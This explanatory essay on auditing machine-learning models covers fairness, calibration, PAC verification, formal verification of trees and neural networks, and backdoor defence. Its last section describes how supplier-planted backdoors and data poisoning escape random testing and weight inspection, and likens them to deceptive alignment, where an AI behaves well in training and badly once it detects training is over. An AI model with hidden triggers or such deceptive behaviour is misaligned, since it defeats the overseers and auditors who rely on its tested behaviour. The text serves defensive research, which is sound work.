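$$\gamma = \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

For ρ = 0.5 this is 1/12, or 8.3 percentage points. The lender approves two-thirds of the favoured half and one-third of the other, and no half-space group defined by the protected features fares worse by this measure. Regressing the lender's decisions on the protected features gives the direction that separates these halves, so an auditor who knows only that the model is linear can estimate that direction from a sample.

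A model that uses few attributes can also shorten the search for unfair conjunctions. Suppose a scorecard uses ten of 100 statistically independent yes-or-no attributes. Adding an unused attribute to a group's definition makes the group smaller without changing its approval rate, so it can only lower the unfairness score. The auditor can therefore ignore the other 90 attributes and check 59,049 subgroups instead of 5 × 10⁴⁷. In real populations, attributes are correlated, as race often is with neighbourhood, so the group with the highest unfairness score may be one defined by an unused attribute. A decision tree's structure helps less, because a program can add up the approvals in any one group leaf by leaf but still has to search through the groups.

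### Predictions that nobody could improve

Many lenders use a model that outputs a probability of default instead of a decision. The model is calibrated if 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% risk default, and likewise for every other value. People can act on calibrated predictions without adjusting them. If the predictions aren't calibrated, someone could do better by adjusting them first, for instance by treating every 20% as 30%. Hu and Wu introduced a measure called calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could gain from such an adjustment in any decision whose stakes stay within a fixed range.

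No finite sample is enough to estimate this loss if every adjustment counts. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the adjustments to a chosen family. Each adjustment gives a yes-or-no rule for whether the adjusted prediction is at least one half. If these rules have VC dimension d, about d/ε² samples are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, up to a logarithmic factor. An auditor needs at least on the order of √d samples even to tell perfect calibration from a loss above 1/8.

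The lower bound comes from the birthday problem. Suppose a model gives 5,000 different predictions between 25% and 75%, all equally common. In one population, each applicant defaults independently with the predicted probability. In another, a single random draw with that probability decides the outcome for everyone with the same prediction, so they all default or all repay. The model is perfectly calibrated in the first population and badly wrong in the second. An auditor can't tell the populations apart until two sampled applicants have the same prediction, and it takes a sample of 84 to have an even chance of including such a pair.

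Adjustments that never reverse the order of two predictions have d = 1, so covering them takes few samples. But smooth adjustments, which never move two predictions further apart, have infinite VC dimension, because a smooth curve can cross one half any number of times and each crossing flips a decision. Gopalan and colleagues proved that no finite sample is enough for smooth adjustments unless the auditor also requires that the decision-maker's losses change smoothly with the prediction.

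The auditor uses only predictions and outcomes, so the number of distinct predictions matters but the model's inner workings don't. A scorecard with ten questions worth one point each has only 11 possible totals, so any adjustment amounts to choosing 11 numbers, and d is effectively at most 11. An owner can get the same benefit from a neural network by rounding its predictions to 11 values.

### Is there a better model?

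A client who pays a company to train a model may want to know whether the company did a good job. A cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training program isn't enough to show this, because the data may have been poor. Measuring the model's error rate isn't enough either, because an error rate of 15% could be excellent or terrible, depending on what other models could achieve.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, turned this into a formal task called PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning. A prover, here the owner, tries to convince a verifier, here the auditor, that a model h is nearly as good as the best in a family H:

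$$L(h) \le \min_{h' \in H} L(h') + \varepsilon$$

L is the error rate on the population. The owner and the auditor can draw labelled samples and exchange messages, and the auditor then either accepts a model or rejects the owner's claim. If the owner is honest, the auditor must, with probability at least 1 − δ, accept a model that satisfies the inequality. The probability that the auditor accepts a model that violates the inequality must be at most δ, even if the owner is dishonest, has unlimited computing power and knows the population perfectly.

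An ordinary random sample is enough to estimate the left side of the inequality. The right side is harder to estimate because it contains the error rate of the best rival. This difficulty disappears when the owner and the verifier both know that some model in the family makes no errors. The owner then hands over such a model, and the usual 299 cases without an error are enough to confirm that its error rate is below 1%. Finding the model from scratch takes at least on the order of d/ε samples, where d is the family's VC dimension, so the saving has no upper limit as d grows.

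Without that knowledge, the saving depends on the family. Goldwasser and colleagues found one family, built from d separate thresholds, for which the auditor needs roughly the square root of the number of samples that learning takes. The guarantee in that case was weaker, allowing up to twice the best error rate plus ε. They also constructed a family for which verification takes as many samples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, if the auditor may only accept models from the family. For rules that combine only a few of the patterns in a Fourier expansion, the saving is in the kind of data the auditor needs. The owner chooses queries to find a good model, and the auditor checks it with random samples alone.

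Mutreja and Shafer (2026) proved in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* that no family allows much more than this square-root saving, because the auditor always needs at least on the order of √d/ε² samples once d is large. To see why, suppose the family shatters d equally common types of applicant, and consider two possible populations. In one, a fair coin toss decides whether each applicant defaults, so every model is wrong half the time. In the other, each type has a slightly likelier outcome, either default or repayment, which occurs with probability (1 + b)/2. A model that predicts the likelier outcome for every type is wrong only (1 − b)/2 of the time.

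An owner who offers a useless model and claims that nothing better exists is honest in the first population and lying in the second. The owner can send the same messages in both, so the auditor has to tell the populations apart using its own sample. They differ only in that two applicants of the same type have the same outcome with probability (1 + b²)/2 in the second population, instead of one half. A sample of n applicants contains about n²/2d same-type pairs, and detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/b⁴ of them. So n has to be on the order of √d/b², where b is a small multiple of ε.

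### A protocol for intervals

Mutreja and Shafer also found a protocol that nearly reaches this limit for one family. Suppose a model predicts repayment for applicants whose income falls in any of up to d separate intervals, and default for everyone else. The protocol works as follows:

1. The owner draws a large labelled sample and cuts the income scale into 12d/ε cells, each with the same share of the sample.
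2. The owner sends the auditor the cell boundaries and a table with the share of the sample that falls in each cell and repaid, and the share that falls in it and defaulted.
3. The auditor checks that the two shares for each cell add up to ε/12d, and rejects the table if they don't.
4. The auditor draws a much smaller labelled sample, notes the cell and outcome of each case, and runs a statistical test of whether the sample fits the table. The test rejects tables that are further than ε/6 from the truth.
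5. If the table passes, the auditor computes which set of d intervals makes the fewest errors on it, and accepts that model.

The table is detailed enough because d intervals have only 2d endpoints, so at most 2d cells contain one. Together, those cells hold about ε/6 of the population. In every other cell, the model gives everyone the same prediction, so an applicant's position within the cell doesn't matter. Every model's error rate on the table is therefore within ε/2 of its true error rate, and the best model on the table is within ε of the best in the family.

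The auditor saves samples because checking a table takes far fewer of them than compiling one. The test looks at how often cases land in the same cell with the same outcome, which again takes roughly the square root of the number of entries. For d = 10,000, leaving out constants and logarithms, the orders of magnitude are:

| Task | Formula | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure one model's error rate | 1/ε² | 100 | 10,000 |
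| Verify against the best rival (lower bound, any family) | √d/ε² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Verify with the interval protocol (auditor) | √d/ε^2.5 | 32,000 | 10 million |
| Learn the best model without help | d/ε² | 1 million | 100 million |
| Supply the table (honest owner) | d²/ε⁴ | 10¹² | 10¹⁶ |

At ε = 0.1 the auditor needs about a thirtieth of the data that learning would take, but the honest owner needs a million times more than that. To be sure of passing the test, the owner must keep the total error across the table's 2.4 million entries to no more than about one part in 100,000. Few lenders will ever see a trillion loans, so the protocol shows that such an audit is possible in principle but impractical for a family this rich.

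Owners rarely claim to have found the best model in a family, because most training methods can't guarantee it. Mutreja and Shafer therefore define a second task, checking that a model is at most ε worse than a particular algorithm's output would be on average. For algorithms that learn about the population only through queries for averages, they give a protocol in which the number of samples the auditor needs depends on how finely each batch of queries divides the population. If a batch divides it into s parts, the auditor needs roughly √s samples, while running the algorithm could take about s.

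None of these numbers depends on whether the audited model is simple, and an auditor can't learn how well its rivals would do by reading its weights. A simple family of rivals does help. If the rivals are ten-question scorecards, an auditor can learn a nearly optimal one from a modest sample without the owner's help. But the claim is then weaker, because the best scorecard may still be much worse than a neural network. The auditor can also name the rivals in advance. An auditor needs 2,120 labelled cases to estimate the error rates of 1,000 particular models to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once, even if all the models are large networks.

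## Proving that no input causes a failure

An auditor who needs to show that a model never fails, but can't check every possible input one by one, can use formal verification. In this method, a program computes a proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. The program's running time depends heavily on how the model is built.

### One tree

Suppose the lender uses a decision tree with five leaves, and measures income and debt in thousands.

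| Leaf | Income | Debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | up to 30 | up to 5 | approve |
| B | up to 30 | above 5 | refuse |
| C | above 30 | up to 20 | approve |
| D | above 30, up to 60 | above 20 | refuse |
| E | above 60 | above 20 | approve |

The tests on the path to a leaf restrict each feature to an interval, so each leaf covers a box of possible applicants. *Robustness Verification for Knowledge-Based Logic of Risky Driving Scenes* (2023) describes the standard method for a single tree, which computes these boxes and compares them with the set of inputs being checked.

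One applicant has reported an income of 40 and a debt of 12, and the tree approves the loan. The auditor wants to prove that the decision would stay the same if each figure were wrong by up to 6. The true figures then lie in a box with incomes from 34 to 46 and debts from 6 to 18. Leaves A and B apply only to incomes of at most 30, and leaves D and E only to debts above 20, so no point in the box reaches them. Every pair of figures in the box therefore reaches leaf C, which approves the loan, so the property holds.

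If each figure could be wrong by up to 9, the box would run from 31 to 49 in income and from 3 to 21 in debt. It would overlap leaf D, and the auditor would have a counterexample, because the tree refuses the loan at an income of 40 and a debt of 21.

*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) showed that the time to verify a single tree grows only in proportion to its size. A tree with 1,048,576 leaves and 200 features needs at most about 210 million interval comparisons, which a computer can do in about a second.

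Some properties take more work to prove. To show that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal, the auditor has to compare every approving leaf with every refusing leaf. The small tree has six such pairs, and none violates this property. The large tree has about 275 billion pairs if half its leaves approve.

### Many trees

Owners often combine many trees, because an ensemble usually predicts better than one tree. A random forest takes a vote among its trees, while boosted trees add up their scores. The auditor can't check each tree separately and count how many votes could change, because one tree might vote to refuse the applicant only if the true income is higher than reported, and another only if it is lower, so no single error changes both votes.

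The auditor therefore has to consider combinations of leaves, one from each tree. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations. Chen and colleagues represent the search as a graph in which each leaf is a node and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. When every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share at least one point. So if a set has one leaf from each tree and every two of its leaves are joined, some applicant reaches exactly those leaves. Among these sets, the auditor looks for the one with the worst total score.

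This search is manageable when there are few features. The 100 trees contain 700 thresholds in total. If the thresholds are split evenly between two features, they cut the population into 351 × 351 = 123,201 cells, and the auditor can check them all. Split evenly among ten features, the same thresholds produce about 3 × 10¹⁸ cells.

Kantchelian and co-authors proved in 2016 that verifying tree ensembles is NP-hard in general. An auditor can use a solver for mixed integer linear programs, which are systems of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. The program grows only in proportion to the ensemble, but *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) warns that solving it can take prohibitively long with many trees or many features. Chen and colleagues found a method that was hundreds of times faster on ensembles trained on ten data sets. It doesn't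 always find the smallest error that changes a decision, but it gives a guaranteed lower limit on that error, and the auditor can stop it at any time.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found that verification time grew exponentially with model size. Random forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, which were less robust. Some of that difference may come from the depth and number of the trees, which also varied.

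*Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara et al., 2023) avoids the hard cases by restricting the ensemble during training. In the resulting "large-spread" ensembles, different trees' thresholds on the same feature are more than twice as far apart as the largest error the auditor wants to cover. Suppose that error is 3, and three trees split on incomes of 30, 40 and 50. A reported income of 38 could be anything from 35 to 41, so it can cross only the threshold at 40. An error in one feature can therefore affect at most one tree, and counting votes tree by tree gives the right answer. If 60 of 101 trees approve an applicant and errors can flip at most nine of those votes, the decision cannot change, because at least 51 trees still approve.

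With N nodes in m trees, this check takes time on the order of N + m log m. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) extends the idea to boosted trees and reports state-of-the-art accuracy on public data sets. Even an unreadable ensemble of hundreds of trees can therefore be easy to verify, as long as its thresholds meet this condition.

### A small neural network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose the lender's network has two of these units and computes a risk score

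$$s = \text{ReLU}(x + z) + \text{ReLU}(x - z)$$

where x and z are two facts about the applicant, in standard deviations from the average. The lender refuses anyone who scores above 2.5. The auditor wants to prove that the lender refuses nobody whose x and z both lie between −1 and 1.

The quickest method passes intervals through the network. Both x + z and x − z lie between −2 and 2, so each unit outputs at most 2 and the score is at most 4. This bound is too loose to prove a limit of 2.5 because the method doesn't account for the fact that x + z and x − z can't both be 2.

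An exact method splits the problem into cases according to which units are on:

| x + z | x − z | Score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x | 2 |
| positive | negative | x + z | 2 |
| negative | positive | x − z | 2 |
| negative | negative | 0 | 0 |

Within each case the score is a weighted sum, so its highest value is easy to find. The score doesn't exceed 2 in any case, which proves the property. But each undecided unit doubles the number of cases, so 300 undecided units could require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, again about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

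Researchers call a unit stable if it is always on or always off within the box, and stable units need no split. If x lies between 0.5 and 1 and z between −0.4 and 0.4, both sums are positive, so the score is 2x and one case is enough.

Bound propagation gives better limits than intervals without splitting. If a unit's sum a can range from l (negative) to u (positive), a straight line bounds its output from above:

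$$\text{ReLU}(a) \le \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the limits are (x + z)/2 + 1 and (x − z)/2 + 1. When the program adds them, z cancels out, leaving x + 2, which is at most 3. That is lower than 4 but still above 2.5.

Branch-and-bound combines the two ideas by splitting only where the bounds are too weak. If x + z is negative, the first unit is off and the score is at most (x − z)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so this branch needs no further work. If x + z is positive, the bound is still 3, so the program also splits on the second unit and gets a bound of 2 in both cases. This proves the property with three cases instead of four. In larger networks, good bounds can remove far more cases.

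### Hard in the worst case

Katz and co-authors argued in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange showed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one layer, simple properties and very limited choices of weights. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), shows that this is still true if all units are ReLUs.

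The proofs turn logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT puzzle, each clause lists three conditions, and the task is to set every variable to 0 (false) or 1 (true) so that each clause has at least one true condition. For example, the clause "a or not b or c" fails only if a and c are 0 and b is 1. The unit ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other setting of 0s and 1s. Another unit rules out values between 0 and 1, because x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Adding up such terms gives a small network in which a certain output is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore be used to solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

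This shows how badly the worst cases can grow, but an auditor has to verify one particular model. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest that included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the thirteen tools settled all 100, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds per network. Random puzzles of that size are easy for modern solvers, though much larger ones can be intractable.

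Having few inputs also makes verification easier. In a layer of n units with two inputs, each unit switches on or off along a straight line in the input plane. The lines divide the plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, each with one combination of units on and off. For 700 units, that is at most 245,351 combinations, out of 2⁷⁰⁰ conceivable ones.

### What verifiers could settle in 2026

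Each case in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool succeeds by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The main track had 3,373 cases and 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 cases, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

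| Network | Weights | Inputs | Time limit per case | Cases settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial test networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 600 s | 32 of 32 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | about 27 s | 80 of 80 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
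| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s on average | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights predicts these results poorly. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers, yet the winner settled every VGG-16 case and only 62% of the transformer cases. Transformers use operations that are more complicated than ReLU units and harder to bound tightly. The drone controller has only 275 weights, but just two tools could prove anything about it. For the traffic-sign networks, which round most of their weights to +1 or −1, the winner found 36 counterexamples and no tool produced a proof.

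The choice of cases also affects the percentages. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks and left out images that basic bound propagation could already verify, so the tools would settle a larger share of unfiltered images. In the VGG-16 cases, the allowed changes range from one pixel to the whole image, and changing one pixel probably leaves most units stable.

Verifiers have improved quickly. Checking the collision-avoidance properties originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. Three tools now settle all 186, each within two minutes, and the winner settles many of them in about two seconds. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the same tool settled 129 of 200 CIFAR-100 cases that year, though the 2025 and 2026 contests may not have used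 the same images. Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026, settled 3,108 cases. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

Splitting still accounts for much of this success. An intentionally basic entry searched for counterexamples and then tried bound propagation without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs, about a quarter of the winner's proof count. It also had no graphics processor, so splitting may not explain the whole gap.

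### When the proof is wrong

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. In 2026 the organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from one of the leading tools, and one from the winner. In 2025 another tool came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the results to allow for tiny rounding differences, 19 of those proofs conflicted with counterexamples.

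False proofs are harder to notice when nobody has a counterexample. In 2026 the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, far more than the competition's winner. The α,β-CROWN team had removed images with known counterexamples when it built the benchmark, so a false proof would probably have gone undetected. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, so its 200 reported proofs need independent checking.

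Rounding is a further problem because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while real computers round at every step. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers therefore can't certify that the software itself is free of faults. It tests general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C examples, but the largest network has only 170,000 weights. Ladner and colleagues want future contests to require proofs that a separate program can check, like the one Blanchard and colleagues produced for five-state Turing machines.

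### Models built to be verified

An owner can make a network harder to verify without changing any of its answers. Suppose a unit's sum a always lies between 1 and 3, so the unit is stable. The owner can replace it with

$$2 + \text{ReLU}(a - 2) - \text{ReLU}(2 - a)$$

which always equals a but contains two undecided units. A program called Relusplitter makes changes of this general kind to produce test cases. The winner settled 171 of 220 of its cases in 2025 and all 120 in a different set in 2026. Since both versions of a network compute the same function, no measure of capacity or accuracy can explain why one takes longer to verify.

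Owners can also use this effect to make verification easier. In 2019 Xiao and co-authors trained image classifiers to have more weights equal to zero and more stable units. To make more units stable, they penalised those whose lower and upper bounds had opposite signs. Zero weights alone made some previously intractable checks feasible, and stable units then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

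Later methods train the network directly against the bounds that a verifier would compute, which usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Training this way doesn't guarantee a quick proof. For six such networks, with 10,000 cases each, Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN failed to settle a case within 1,000 seconds.

| Data set and largest change to each pixel value | Standard network | Wider network |
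|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

A wider network took more work to verify in two of the three comparisons. In the other, width made almost no difference, even though the changes were four times as large as in the first row. Training against larger changes probably pushes the network harder towards a form that the verifier can handle.

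Another approach is to replace the network with a decision tree. VIPER, which Bastani and co-authors introduced in 2018, does this for policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation. A neural network first learns the task by trial and error. A tree then learns to imitate the network, giving more weight to situations where a wrong action would do serious harm, and trains on the situations that its own actions lead to. The resulting trees performed as well as the original networks on three small tasks. Bastani and co-authors proved that one tree never loses a simplified version of the video game Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart.

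A smaller example shows how such a proof can cover all future time. Suppose a decision tree controls the water level in a tank, and leaks or rain can lower or raise the level by up to 1 at each step.

| Level now | Action | Level after one step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | add 2 | 3 to 7 |
| above 4, up to 7 | do nothing | above 3, up to 8 |
| above 7, up to 9 | drain 2 | above 4, up to 8 |

If the level is between 2 and 9, the next level is between 3 and 8. That is inside the original range, so the same argument applies at every later step and the tank never overflows or runs dry. The proof takes only three interval calculations. Without such a range, the auditor might have to follow every sequence of actions, about 3.5 billion over 20 steps. The proof assumes that leaks and rain never change the level by more than 1.

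Verifiers can now do the same for some neural controllers, without extracting a tree. One benchmark in the 2026 contest tests whether a system that starts in a safe region always stays there. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights and two to six inputs. Three tools settled all twelve cases, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six, under an average time limit of about a minute and a half. A tree is still easier to check, but for controllers of this size an owner may no longer need one to get a proof.

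### Properties that nobody can write down

A verifier can only prove a property that someone has stated exactly. Stating one is feasible for collision avoidance, where the five inputs describe the positions and movements of aircraft and the outputs are turn advisories. For images, researchers usually settle for a claim about small changes to one picture, such as "no change of up to 1/255 in any pixel value alters the answer". Such a proof doesn't cover other pictures or show that the original answer was right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) avoids calling such claims "specifications" and uses "properties" instead.

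Nobody has an exact definition of "harmful" or "honest" in terms of a model's inputs and outputs, so for the sentence classifiers in the 2026 contest, researchers used a substitute. One classifier is meant to help screen questions that could lead a medical chatbot to give harmful advice. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network classifies. To define a property to verify, the researchers reworded a sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

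The winner settled all 1,080 of these cases, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But a counterexample may be a point that corresponds to no real sentence, and a new rewording with the same meaning may fall outside the box. The proof also does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and it assumes that people labelled the original sentence correctly.

A simpler model doesn't solve this problem. The auditor can quickly prove that the lender's five-leaf tree never refuses someone because their income rose, but to prove that the tree is fair, someone would first have to define fairness in terms of income and debt.

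## Hidden behaviour on rare inputs

A model can pass every test and still misbehave on inputs that nobody checked. Suppose the lender buys its network from an outside supplier, who has secretly made it approve anyone who abbreviates their address in a certain way. The secret change is called a backdoor, and an input that activates it is called a trigger. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a tax authority whose supplier sells tax evaders small edits that get a fraudulent filing past the screening model.

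Random testing is nearly useless here because triggers are so rare that the auditor would need far too many tests to have a good chance of seeing one. Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that current methods for aligning AI systems have a similar gap, because they improve average behaviour without guaranteeing much about the worst case. Reading the weights may not help either, since cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of tampering are undetectable by any efficient inspection of the model alone.

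Each time an application arrives, a defender can still ask the narrower question of whether that input is a trigger. Whether the defender can answer it depends on the capacity of the model family.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this question as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a population of inputs and an original model from some family.
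2. A random draw from the population determines the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses an altered model from the same family. It must give a different answer from the original on the trigger, but the two may disagree on at most a share ε of the population.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original model with a random input, or the altered model with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the model's full description and run it on random inputs, says whether the input is a trigger.

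A defender who guesses at random wins half the time. An attacker who breaks the conditions in step 3 automatically loses the rounds in which the defender receives the altered model.

The trigger has to be random because an attacker who knew it in advance could defeat any defender, even with a very simple family of models. Suppose there are a million equally common types of applicant and each model in the family approves exactly one type, which gives a VC dimension of 1. The attacker could start with the model that approves only the trigger, then switch to one that approves only some other random type. These models differ on just two types in a million. Whether or not the attacker had switched models, the defender would see a model that approves one random type and an applicant whom it almost certainly refuses, so the defender could only guess which case it was in.

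In the actual game, the attacker has to choose the original model before the draw. That model almost certainly refuses the trigger, so the altered model has to approve it. The defender can then win nearly every time by flagging any applicant the model approves.

### How much low capacity helps

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best winning probability a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

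$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where d is the family's VC dimension and Θ hides a constant factor. According to the proof, some defence wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and no defence can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless these fall below one half. Linear classifiers with 999 features have a VC dimension of 1,000, which gives the following limits.

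| Largest share of answers the attacker may change | A defence can guarantee at least | No defence can guarantee more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 50.05% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 99.5% |
| 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |

In this game, rare triggers are the easiest to defend against, even though they are the hardest to find by random testing. A model family with limited capacity contains few models that differ from the original on only a small number of inputs, so the attacker has few options.

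In the first row, the attacker can pick a population with 999 types of applicant, each making up one case in a thousand, on which the family can produce any pattern of decisions. Changing the decision on one type gives another pattern that could equally well have been the original, so the defender can't detect the change.

A smaller family lets the defender cope with larger changes. For scorecards with 40 questions, whose VC dimension is 41, the proof guarantees the defender a 99% chance of winning as long as the attacker changes the scorecard's output on at most one input in 61,500. For a VC dimension of 1,000, the limit is one in 1.5 million. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of a neural network at roughly its number of parameters, so the limit for the lender's network with 50 million weights is about one in 75 billion.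 The true limit for networks may be less strict, because the defence relies on learning, and networks often learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests.

The defence tries to work out what the original model would have decided. It uses a prediction method from 1994 that takes m − 1 of a model's decisions on random cases and predicts the decision on another random case, with an error rate of at most d/m. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and changes to at most one answer in a million, the defender proceeds as follows:

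1. Draw 200,000 random applicants and record what the suspect model decides for each.
2. Use only these decisions to predict the decision on the application in question.
3. Repeat this with fresh applicants, say 2,000 times.
4. Flag the application if most of the predictions disagree with what the model actually decides.

A larger sample would make each prediction more accurate, but it would also be more likely to include an answer that the attacker changed. With 200,000 applicants, the chance of including one is at most 20%, so most samples contain only original decisions. On those samples, the prediction method errs at most 0.5% of the time. From this, Christiano and colleagues' argument gives a false-alarm rate of at most 1% and a missed-trigger rate of at most about 2%. The average of these two limits is a 1.5% error rate, which corresponds to the 98.5% in the table.

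The defender doesn't need to know who repaid a loan, because the labels are the model's own decisions. But checking one application takes 400 million runs of the model, and the prediction method takes exponential time. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. A 1% false alarm rate could mean flagging 10,000 ordinary applicants in a million to catch a single trigger.

### Defenders with limited time

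A practical defence has to run in polynomial time. If a family of models has a polynomial-time learning algorithm, the defender can use it in place of the slow prediction method, so every efficiently learnable family is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least if programs have access to a shared random function. Christiano and colleagues used such a function to build a family that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is trivial to defend. Any two of its models give different outputs on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an altered model that is close enough to the original. They conjecture that a similar family exists without the random function.

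For Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks, there is provably no efficient defence under certain cryptographic assumptions. An efficient defender can do barely better than guessing, even if the attacker changes the answer on only one input. With unlimited time, the defender would almost always win against such a small change, because the circuits' VC dimension is tiny compared with the number of possible inputs. Low capacity therefore ensures that a defence exists, but it may take too long to run.

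Decision trees allow a much faster defence when the inputs are yes-or-no answers and all combinations are equally common. Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, the application form has 40 questions, and the attacker may change the tree's decision on fewer than one application in ten billion. The defender follows an application down the tree and flags it if the path tests 17 or more different questions.

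A leaf that deep holds at most one applicant in 131,072. Even if all 1,000 leaves were that small, together they would hold less than 1% of applicants, so an unaltered tree rarely causes a false alarm. An altered tree has to give the trigger a new answer, and it gives that answer to everyone who follows the trigger's path in both the original and altered trees. If each path tested at most 16 questions, at least one applicant in 4.3 billion would follow both, which is more than the attacker is allowed to change. One path must therefore be longer, and it is almost certainly the one in the altered tree.

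This check takes no longer than making the decision, and the defender never has to read the rest of the tree. The check relies on both the tree's structure and its limited size. The proof doesn't cover real loan applications, where answers are correlated, although Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other populations.

Backdoors interest researchers as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training and badly once it detects that training is over. The analogy is weakest where it assumes that the backdoor's trigger is drawn at random, because a system that reasons about whether it is being trained would not misbehave at random. The Alignment Research Center also warns that a defender who trains new models to predict the old one's behaviour might reproduce the problem. A check on how the model reached its answer, like the one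 for decision trees, might carry over better to deceptive alignment. There are few examples of such checks so far, and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the centre's research agenda, lists a tool for them as optional.

### Reconstructing the hidden rule

An attacker without access to the weights may be able to influence only the training data, for instance by labelling examples that contain a trigger with the answer they want. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved that if the model learns the rule for recognising triggers only from such labels, a defender can reconstruct the rule with no more labelled examples than the attacker used to install it.

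The proof is short. The backdoor works on new inputs only if the training process learns the hidden rule from the attacker's examples. A defender with the same number of examples, labelled as triggers or not, can run the same process and get a model that recognises triggers about as accurately as the backdoored model does. If a rule is too hard to learn efficiently, the attacker can't install it this way. Basing the rule on a secret key makes no difference, because the key still affects the model only through the labels.

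Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker trained each model to respond to triggers with a fixed phrase, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether a list was a trigger. The table gives their accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

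| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

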